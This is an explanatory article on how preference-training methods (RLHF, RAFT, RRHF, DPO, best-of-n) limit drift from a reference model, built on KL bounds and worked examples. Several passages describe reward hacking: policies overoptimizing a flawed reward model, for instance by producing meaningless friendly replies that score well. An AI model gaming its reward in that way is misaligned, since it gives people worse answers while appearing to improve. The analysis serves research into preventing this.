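# What keeps reward-ranking and direct preference training from drifting and overoptimizing

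## How ranking and preference methods train a model, and how they can go wrong

Preference tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Its purpose is to make the model give the answers that people like best. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a second model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. RLHF works, but it is expensive because the usual algorithm keeps four large models in memory at once, and it is sensitive to its many settings.

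In 2023 several groups proposed ways to train a model on human preferences with little more than ordinary supervised training. Some of their methods draw several answers to each prompt, rank them by score and train on the ranking. Others skip the scoring model and train directly on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Scores and marked pairs are only stand-ins for what people want, and a model that trains on either for long enough can drift far from where it began and give bad answers that score well. RLHF's objective includes a penalty to discourage this. The simpler methods often drop the penalty, which leaves open what, if anything, limits the drift instead.

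### Policies, rewards and preferences

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to every possible answer y. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines π(y|x) as the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

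Before preference training, developers almost always fine-tune the raw model on good example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training then starts from the SFT model, and a frozen copy of that model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref. Drift is the distance between the trained policy and this frozen copy.

The scoring model, or reward model, comes from comparisons. In the recipe that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and human labellers pick the one they prefer. A network, often the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns to give each answer a reward r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, links rewards to choices:

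$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under this formula, an answer wins 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher than the other answer's, and 95% of the time when it is three points higher. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The formula also cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real people do have them.

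### Measuring drift

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a forum post, and only three answers are possible: a short accurate summary (A), a fuller accurate one (B), and some friendly phrases with no content (C). The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Training shifts probability from A to B, so the trained policy gives them 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is the sum of three terms: 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.60) = −0.208 for A, 0.69 × ln(0.69/0.39) = 0.394 for B, and zero for C, whose probability has not changed. The total is about 0.19.

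A policy that gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.15, 0.345 and 0.505 has a divergence of 1.73 from the reference policy. Half of its answers are C, the empty pleasantry. The term for C alone is 1.98, because the policy gives that answer fifty times as often as the reference policy does.

This version, which averages over the trained policy's answers, is the reverse KL. The forward KL swaps the two policies and averages over the reference policy's answers. For the first trained policy both are 0.19, but for the second the forward KL is only 0.84, because the reference policy hardly ever produces C and so the average gives it little weight. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) preferred the reverse KL in *RAFT*, the paper behind one of the ranking methods, because it discourages the policy from giving much probability to answers that the starting model would almost never give. If an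 answer is impossible under the reference policy, the reverse KL is infinite whenever the trained policy gives that answer any probability.

In practice, estimating the reverse KL requires answers sampled from the current policy, while answers from the reference policy are enough to estimate the forward KL. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its analysis on this difference.

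### The objective of ordinary RLHF

RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a multiple of the reverse KL:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A larger β penalizes drift more heavily. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm, repeatedly samples answers from the current policy, subtracts β times the log ratio from each answer's reward, and adjusts the weights slightly to favour answers that did better than expected. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

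With the penalty, one can write down the best policy exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. A large β flattens the exponential, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) puts it, so the policy stays near the reference policy but gains less reward.

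Suppose the reward model has come to overrate friendly phrases, so it scores the three summaries A, B and C at 0, 1 and 3, while real readers would score them 0, 1 and −1. The formula then gives the following.

| β | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Mean reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
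| 1 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.97 | 1.99 | −0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.48 | 2.97 | −0.97 |

The mean reward rises with each row of the table, but true quality peaks between β = 2 and β = 1 and then falls sharply. The penalty helps here because the reward model overrates an answer that the reference policy almost never gives. If it had overrated A, which is already common, staying close to the reference policy would have helped little.

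### Ranking methods: RAFT and RRHF

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) replaces PPO with a loop that Dong and colleagues describe in three steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts (2,048 in their language experiments) and draw K answers to each from the current policy, with K at 8, 16 or 32.
2. Score all the answers with the reward model and keep only the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current policy on the kept answers with the ordinary supervised loss. Then go back to step 1 with the new policy, and stop when the reward no longer rises.

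The method loops because sampling more answers per round soon adds little reward. If B bounds the reward, the best of K answers beats a single draw by at most B√(ln K / 2) on average. Going from K = 8 to K = 32 quadruples the sampling but raises that bound by only 29%. A second round does better, since its K answers come from a policy that has already improved. The method uses only the order of the rewards, so the reward model's scale doesn't matter.

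Nothing in these steps mentions the reference policy. The basic objective is expected reward and no more, and a sufficiently powerful model would end up giving the top-scoring answer every time. Dong and colleagues do offer a KL penalty as an option. With it, step 2 ranks answers by

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

so that an answer which the policy has come to favour far more than the reference policy does needs a higher reward to win. The penalty acts only through this choice. It can change which of the K answers wins, but step 3 still trains on the winner in the ordinary way.

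RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback), from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, keeps the losing answers and learns from their order. For each prompt it takes k answers from any source: the model itself, a stronger model such as ChatGPT, or human writers. A reward model or a human labeller supplies the scores r_i. The policy then gives each answer a score of its own, the average log-probability per token:

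$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \ln \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Dividing by the length |y_i| matters because each extra token lowers the total log-probability, which would otherwise put long answers at a disadvantage. The loss has two parts:

$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j), \qquad L_{\mathrm{ft}} = -\sum_t \ln \pi(y_{\mathrm{best},t} \mid x, y_{\mathrm{best},<t})$$

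The ranking loss penalizes every pair in which the policy scores the worse answer as more probable than the better one. Say three answers have rewards 0, 1 and 3, and the policy scores them at −0.9, −1.2 and −1.5, the reverse of the correct order. The three pairs add 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 to the loss, the differences between their scores, for a total of 1.2. Once the order is right, the ranking loss is zero however narrow the gaps, because Yuan and colleagues left out the margin that an earlier ranking loss for summarization had required between neighbouring answers in the ranking. The other part, L_ft, is cross-entropy on the best answer, the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the two.

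RRHF has no KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one because it collects its answers before training begins, whereas PPO samples from a policy that keeps changing. This explains why RRHF omits the penalty, but it doesn't show that the policy stays near its starting point, because the weights still change and nothing measures how far the policy moves. Yuan and colleagues also report that versions of RRHF that sample new answers during training, or in repeated rounds, may learn to exploit the reward model.

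### DPO: from the optimum to a loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor any sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues get there by reading the formula for the best RLHF policy backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, far too many to add up in practice. But it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and Z(x) cancels. What remains is the probability of the labeller's choice in terms of the policy alone. Training then looks for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing

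$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues call β ln(π/π_ref) the implicit reward of an answer. The loss falls when the preferred answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected answer's.

In the summary example, suppose a labeller prefers B to A, and let β be 1. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. When training has moved the probabilities to 0.30 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.01 for the third summary, the log ratio is 0.57 for B and −0.69 for A. The margin between them is 1.26, which lowers the loss to 0.25. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, this margin is relative to the reference policy, so if that policy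 gave A a much higher probability than B, training would have to overcome those odds before B became more likely than A.

The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that grows with how badly the implicit reward misorders the pair. Pairs already ordered correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

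DPO also seemed to remove a source of error. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) identifies two approximations in RLHF: that numerical rewards can replace pairwise preferences, and that a reward model will remain accurate on the new kinds of answers the policy produces as it changes. DPO bypasses the second because it has no separate reward model. The DPO paper left open whether this prevents overoptimization, and noted that a slight late decline in its own dialogue results might be an example of it.

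### Overoptimization and overfitting

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. True quality is what people actually want. Nobody can measure it in full, so experimenters usually substitute a gold reward, which comes from a larger reward model or a strong judge that isn't used in training. Overoptimization is further training that raises the proxy reward while true quality falls. The lower rows of the table above show an invented example. In a real example, the sampling version of RRHF produced very friendly but meaningless replies that scored highly on the reward model.

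*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) lists two common explanations for overoptimization. The policy may produce answers unlike any the reward model saw in training, where its scores are unreliable. Or the reward model may have learned a spurious cue from the preference data, such as favoring some surface feature. DPO and related methods have no separate score to exploit, so overoptimization there means that the preference loss keeps falling while true quality also falls.

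Overfitting is a different failure from overoptimization, though the two often occur together. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse, by the same measure, on new examples of the same kind, so a held-out set can be used to detect it. Overoptimization can pass that test because the fault is in the proxy reward itself. The policy's reward on unseen prompts may rise with each round of training while readers like its answers less and less. More prompts of the same kind won't reveal the problem, so the answers have to be evaluated by a judge other than the proxy reward.

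Overfitting and overoptimization are harder to separate in direct preference methods. The policy is its own reward model, so if the implicit reward fits accidents of the training pairs, the policy immediately has the same error. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues describe overfitting as the form that overoptimization takes in supervised learning. The distinction is still useful in practice, because regularization that stops a model from memorizing particular pairs may not prevent it from learning a preference for the wrong thing.

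### Explicit and implicit constraints

Training can limit drift explicitly or implicitly. An explicit constraint is a term added to the objective to limit drift, either a KL penalty or an SFT term. The SFT term is a supervised loss on the preferred answers, used alongside the ranking or preference loss. An implicit constraint results from another part of the training setup, such as the shape of the loss, the choice of training answers, or stopping after three passes through the data.

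| Method | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | none by default; optional KL penalty in the ranking score | each round's answers come from the current policy; number of rounds |
| RRHF | SFT term on the best answer; no KL penalty | answers fixed before training; ranking loss stops at the right order; three epochs |
| DPO | none | reference policy and β inside the loss; fixed pairs; length of training |

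RAFT implicitly limits how far the model can move in a single round. An answer can be selected only if it appears among the K draws, and the chance of that is at most K times its probability in one draw. So if fine-tuning reproduced the best-of-K choice exactly, no answer's probability could grow by more than a factor of K, and the reverse KL from one round to the next could not exceed ln K, about 2.1 for K = 8. But these factors multiply across rounds, so after ten rounds the bound on the log ratio is ten times as high, which is too loose to matter in practice. The limit on total drift therefore depends on the number of rounds, and the stopping rule depends only on the reward.

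RRHF's SFT term trains the policy to imitate the best answer in the set, whatever its source. This reinforces something the model could already do if the model wrote the answer, but pulls the policy away from its starting point if ChatGPT wrote it. An SFT term keeps the policy close to the data, so it keeps the policy close to the reference policy only to the extent that the data resemble what the reference policy writes.

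The DPO loss contains no KL term, although surveys commonly credit DPO with a built-in KL constraint. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the objective as implicitly enforcing one, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) traces the constraint to the presence of the reference policy in the loss. The loss does include the reference policy and β, but β multiplies a margin between two answers, whereas in the RLHF objective it multiplies the KL distance from the reference policy.

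In the three-summary example, a KL penalty would distinguish two policies that have the same DPO loss on the pair in which B beats A. The first policy gives A, B and the empty answer C probabilities of 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. The second halves the probabilities of A and B to 0.15 and 0.345, which raises C to 0.505. Both log ratios fall by the same amount, so their difference stays at 1.26 and the loss stays at 0.25. The reverse KL, however, is 0.19 for the first policy and 1.73 for the second.

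The KL constraint in the derivation limits how far a policy can move from the reference policy only if something also limits the reward. A lemma in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that any policy that only gives answers possible under the reference policy is the exact optimum of the KL-regularized RLHF objective for its own implicit reward. This holds however far the policy has moved, though a more distant policy has a more extreme implicit reward.

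If the implicit reward were correct for every possible answer, DPO would arrive at the RLHF policy and so stay equally close to the reference policy. Song and colleagues call such accuracy unrealistic. Training on a finite set of pairs can at best make the reward correct for answers like those in the data, so the regularization holds only for those answers. They prove that the reverse KL between the trained and reference policies can even be infinite when the data leave some answers out. Raheja and Pochhi similarly object that the constraint holds at the optimal solution but not during the training that leads to it.

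The reference policy and β still restrain DPO, but through the shape of its loss. For a labelled choice to have a probability of 95%, the margin between the two log ratios has to reach 2.9 when β is 1, and 29 when β is 0.1. With a large β, the loss therefore flattens early, and training updates become much weaker before the policy has moved much. This restraint depends on the pairs and on when training stops, so DPO belongs with the implicit constraints. HyPO, a variant from Song and colleagues, adds an explicit constraint by keeping the DPO loss, sampling new answers from the policy as it trains, and penalizing the reverse KL on those answers.

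## What trust-region theory guarantees

Reinforcement learning researchers limited how far a policy could move long before anyone applied RLHF to language models. Their trust-region methods, developed on tasks such as simulated walking and Atari games, keep each update close to the current policy, where the data already collected are still a good guide. A theorem supports these methods, but it addresses a different error from the one behind overoptimization, so it doesn't give the KL penalty in RLHF the same support.

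### The bound on a single update

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) treats behaviour as a series of actions a taken in states s. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. A policy's performance η(π) is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The advantage A_π(s,a) is the extra reward π can expect if it takes action a in state s instead of acting as it usually does there.

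The difficulty is to judge a new policy π̃ with data from the old policy π. Schulman and colleagues use a surrogate L_π(π̃), which is the old policy's performance plus an estimated gain:

$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} A_\pi(s,a)\, \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\, \rho_\pi(s)$$

Here ρ_π(s) is the discounted number of visits that the old policy makes to state s. The surrogate combines the new policy's actions with the old policy's states, so it goes wrong to the extent that the new policy ends up in different states. The theorem limits that error:

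$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The KL is an average over the old policy's actions, and the maximum is its value in the state where the two policies differ most.

If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side is exactly η(π), so the policy that maximizes the right-hand side must do at least as well as the old one. A small step usually improves on the old policy, because a step of size h towards better actions raises the surrogate roughly in proportion to h, while the KL penalty grows with h². If the surrogate can be raised this way, the gain from a short enough step exceeds the penalty.

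The guarantee requires very short steps. At γ = 0.99, the penalty coefficient C is 39,600ε. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the steps tiny, so their practical algorithm drops the penalty and caps the average KL of each update at some δ. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, later proved a version of the bound for the average KL. It limits the loss from one capped update to √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)², where ε is now the largest expected advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 1,400ε. No policy could lose more than 100ε anyway, so the bound is informative only when δ is below about 0.00005. The evidence that trust-region training usually improves steadily at practical step sizes is experimental.

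### Where the argument stops

All of this assumes the reward is correct. With a proxy reward, the theorem guarantees only that the proxy reward will not fall. In the three-summary example, the policy at β = 0.25 has the highest mean reward in the table but the worst true quality, and a series of safe trust-region updates could lead to that policy.

The gap is even clearer when a whole answer counts as a single action, as in the RLHF objective. The prompts don't depend on the policy and no later states follow, so γ and C are both 0. The theory then permits a step of any size. The surrogate is exact apart from sampling noise, but the reward model is as wrong as before.

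Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, draw the same distinction. They note that earlier algorithms used KL limits to keep their advantage estimates reliable, whereas RLHF samples from the current policy and has accurate advantages but a misspecified reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that the misspecification depends on the policy, because optimization changes which answers the reward model scores. They object that staying near a reference policy suppresses useful improvement and leaves the wrong objective in place. Their method replaces the KL penalty with a bonus added to the reward, as a hedge against plausible errors in it. In their benchmark, it reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO.

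A trust region also limits only how far the policy drifts in each update, not the total drift, because each update starts from the latest policy. When steps go in the same direction, the total KL grows faster than the sum of their KLs. For example, if a normal distribution keeps its spread and its mean shifts by the same amount in the same direction each time, N steps with a KL of δ each produce a total KL of N²δ. A hundred steps of 0.01 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural) can end 100 nats away. PPO's clipping also limits each step, by discouraging large changes in token probabilities relative to the previous policy. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective is the part that can limit total drift, because it measures distance from a fixed reference policy.

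### What a fixed radius does limit

Let e(y) be the reward model's error on an answer, the proxy reward minus the true one, and let B be the gap between its highest and lowest values. Moving from the reference policy to π changes the average error by at most

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]\big| \;\le\; B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

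TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other. Moving all the probability from the least overrated answer to the most overrated one would raise the average error by B, so moving a fraction TV of it raises the error by at most B·TV, which is the first inequality. The second is Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh (2024) also uses in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* to limit how much a bounded reward can rise. The gain in true quality is the gain in proxy reward minus the rise in average error, so true quality must have improved if the proxy gain exceeds B√(KL/2).

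In the three-summary example, the errors are 0, 0 and 4, so B is 4. At β = 1, the KL is 0.27 and the bound allows the average error to rise by up to 1.5. The actual rise is 0.39. The proxy gain is 0.47, so the bound allows true quality to fall by up to 1.0, but it rises by 0.08.

The bound soon runs out altogether. At 2 nats √(KL/2) reaches 1, and the average error can never change by more than B in any case. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality does better at large distances:

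$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}}$$

| Reverse KL (nats) | Largest change in average error, Pinsker | Largest change, Bretagnolle-Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 B | 0.31 B |
| 0.5 | 0.50 B | 0.63 B |
| 1 | 0.71 B | 0.80 B |
| 2 | B (no information) | 0.93 B |
| 5 | no information | 0.997 B |

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) reports that the Bretagnolle-Huber bound becomes tighter than Pinsker's when KL exceeds about 1.6 nats. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives both Bretagnolle-Huber and a variant, 1 − ½e^(−KL), which is almost identical at large KL. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), on RLHF with delayed feedback, uses the smaller of Pinsker's bound and this variant. In its simulations the combined bound never failed, but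 at small KL it was about ten times too high.

So a radius of a few nats guarantees very little if we know only the reward model's worst-case error. Bounds based on its typical error on the reference policy's answers need other measures of distance, such as coverage or the chi-squared divergence.

Mroueh points out that reward models usually end in a linear layer, which puts no limit on the score, so a finite B may not exist. If the error is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning roughly that extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then its average can change by at most σ√(2 KL). This bound is still informative at 2 nats, but it keeps growing with KL. The same inequality limits the gain in proxy reward for any training algorithm. Since the limits on gain and error both grow with √KL, a KL value alone can't show whether the gain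 exceeds the error.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a tiny radius doesn't limit the mean proxy reward if the proxy's error makes that reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

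Their construction makes answers with extreme rewards slightly more likely. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². If one in a thousand of a policy's answers has a reward above 10,000, the mean rises by at least 10, at a KL of only 0.01. If instead one in 100,000 has a reward above a million, the mean still rises by at least 10, and the KL is 0.00015. This fails with a normally distributed reward, because such extreme answers are so improbable that producing them even rarely requires a large KL.

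Nearly all of this policy's answers are the same as before. If true quality is light-tailed, it stays close to the reference policy's level, so the small radius does prevent a collapse in quality. But the enormous gain in proxy reward brings almost no gain in true quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

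Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound. This result depends heavily on independence, which they say seems to fail in practice. It fails in the three-summary example, where the whole error falls on the worst answer.

They tested two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal in most samples, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. These results make the catastrophic case unlikely for those two models. However, light-tailed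 scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and later reward models could differ.

### Penalties, caps and prices

RLHF usually sets a penalty weight β on the KL, whereas a trust-region radius caps it. For ordinary rewards, both give the same family of policies. According to Mroueh, the best policy under a cap Δ is the RLHF optimum with β replaced by a Lagrange multiplier, chosen so that the KL equals Δ. In the earlier table, β = 1 corresponds to a cap of 0.27 nats and β = 0.5 to a cap of 1.97 nats.

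A penalty fixes how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence, whereas a cap limits the total divergence. If every reward in the three-summary example doubled, the best policy's divergence at β = 1 would rise from 0.27 to 1.97 nats, while the best policy under a cap would stay the same.

A KL penalty with coefficient β still limits how far the optimal policy can be from the reference policy. The RLHF optimum scores at least as high on the penalized objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. Rearranging gives KL ≤ (gain in mean reward)/β. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) use this bound to argue that preference training can leave a model's stored knowledge largely intact, but that training far past the optimum endangers it. They apply the bound to DPO on the premise that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF. The DPO loss has no KL term to stop training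 at that optimum, so something else, such as early stopping, has to do so.

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the penalty coefficient β no longer corresponds to a trust-region radius. The normalizing sum Z(x) is infinite at every β, so the penalized problem has no best policy. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed radius would do little better, since training could keep raising the reward by making rare hacks more extreme while true quality stayed near its starting level.

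### The built-in radius of best-of-n

One round of RAFT imitates best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n draws from the reference policy. The drift this causes is below the earlier limit of ln n nats. Suppose no two answers have the same reward and no single answer is very probable. Give each answer its quantile u, the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. For a random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio of the best-of-n probability of an answer to its reference probability. The KL is the average log of this ratio:

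$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.20 nats. For n = 32 it is 2.50.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed that this formula, which many papers gave as exact, is an upper bound. They also proved that it is nearly exact whenever n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. With just two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds 0.69, however large n is, because the most the policy can do is always give the better one.

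For best-of-n, Mroueh's formula for total variation distance also limits reward error more tightly than Pinsker's inequality does. The distance is at most 0.65 for n = 8 and 0.87 for n = 32, so choosing the best of 8 can raise the average error by at most 65% of its range.

### Filtering as KL regularization

The ratio nuⁿ⁻¹ equals n exp((n − 1) ln u). This has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with ln u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), so eight draws correspond to β = 1/7. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), who train a policy to imitate best-of-n in *BOND*, conclude that best-of-n solves a KL-regularized problem in which n sets the strength of the penalty.

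The reshaped reward ln u depends only on an answer's rank. It is 0 for the best answer, −0.01 at the 99th percentile and −0.69 at the median, and it falls without limit towards the worst. Avoiding bad answers therefore matters much more than achieving extreme scores, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n more robust to reward hacking. That robustness has a limit, because ranking removes the size of an extreme error but still puts the answer with that error first. Kwa and colleagues analyse a policy that keeps only answers above a reward threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality, average true quality returns to the reference level as the threshold rises.

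Best-of-n is one case of a general rule. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, consider any filter that accepts an answer y with a probability a(y) that rises with its reward. The accepted answers follow π_ref(y)a(y)/Z, where Z is the overall acceptance rate. Since a(y) = exp(ln a(y)), this distribution is the optimum of a KL-regularized problem whose reward is β ln a(y). A filter that accepts each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β) reproduces ordinary RLHF exactly, but it may reject nearly every answer. In the three-summary example at β = 0.5, it would accept about one draw in 54.

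The acceptance rate Z limits how far a filter can move the target from the reference policy. No acceptance probability a(y) exceeds 1, so the KL divergence of the accepted answers from the reference policy is at most −ln Z. A filter that keeps half of all answers can therefore move the target by no more than 0.69 nats. The label "KL-regularized" alone guarantees little here, because every policy confined to the reference policy's possible answers is optimal for some reward. For a pass-or-fail filter, *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) states a stronger result, that of all the distributions that always pass, the filtered one is the closest to the original model in reverse KL.

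The reference policy in this argument is whichever model wrote the answers, which in RRHF may be ChatGPT.

Fine-tuning then has to move the policy to the filtered distribution, which I will write as q. The supervised loss, averaged over the kept answers, is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\ln \pi(y)] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) + H(q)$$

where the entropy H(q) does not depend on the policy. Minimizing the loss therefore minimizes a forward KL, with the target q in the place of the reference policy. This penalizes the policy heavily for giving almost no probability to an answer that the filter kept. It is more lenient about probability on answers that the filter rejected, so a policy that can't fit q exactly tends to spread too widely. RL with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse KL to its own target and tends to concentrate on a few good answers.

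Experiments show both tendencies. Kruszewski and colleagues trained models to write computer-checked proofs. Models trained with settings near the forward KL proved more theorems within 256 attempts, while those trained with settings near the reverse KL were more often right on a single attempt. Sessa and colleagues found that the forward KL alone gave lower reward quantiles on news summaries than the reverse KL or an equal mix of the two.

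### Fifteen rounds of best-of-8

RAFT repeats the filter each round on answers from the latest policy. Assume that fine-tuning fits the kept answers exactly and that no two answers tie. The best of K answers, each of which is already the best of K, is simply the best of K² original draws. After T rounds the policy is the best of K^T draws from the original reference policy, as Sessa and colleagues observe, and its KL is

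$$\ln K^T - \frac{K^T - 1}{K^T} \;\approx\; T \ln K - 1$$

Fifteen rounds of choosing the best of K = 8 draws are equivalent to choosing the best of 8¹⁵, or about 35 trillion, draws once. Each round moves the policy only 1.20 nats from the previous round's policy, but after all fifteen it is about 30 nats from where it started.

This calculation is idealized, because real fine-tuning fits imperfectly and has to generalize from one batch of prompts to others. The formula also overstates the distance if the highest-scoring answer has a probability well above one in 35 trillion, because 35 trillion draws would then include it many times. Long free-form answers may be less probable than that, but short ones usually aren't. In the three-summary example, the total could never exceed 4.6 nats, the distance reached by always giving answer C.

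Still, the steady growth that the formula predicts resembles what Sessa and colleagues measured when they trained Gemma 7B, an open Google model, to imitate the best of two answers from a slowly updated copy of itself. Its KL from the original model rose linearly while the reward kept rising. A KL penalty also allows this drift if its reference policy is updated during training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining on samples selected by a reward drives the expected reward all the way to its maximum.

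## What a loss on preference pairs leaves free

Direct preference methods train on comparisons between answers, which don't determine how probable either answer should be. A policy can therefore fit every comparison in the data and still give most of its probability to answers that the data don't contain. Filtering methods instead train on the answers they keep, which raises the probability of each one.

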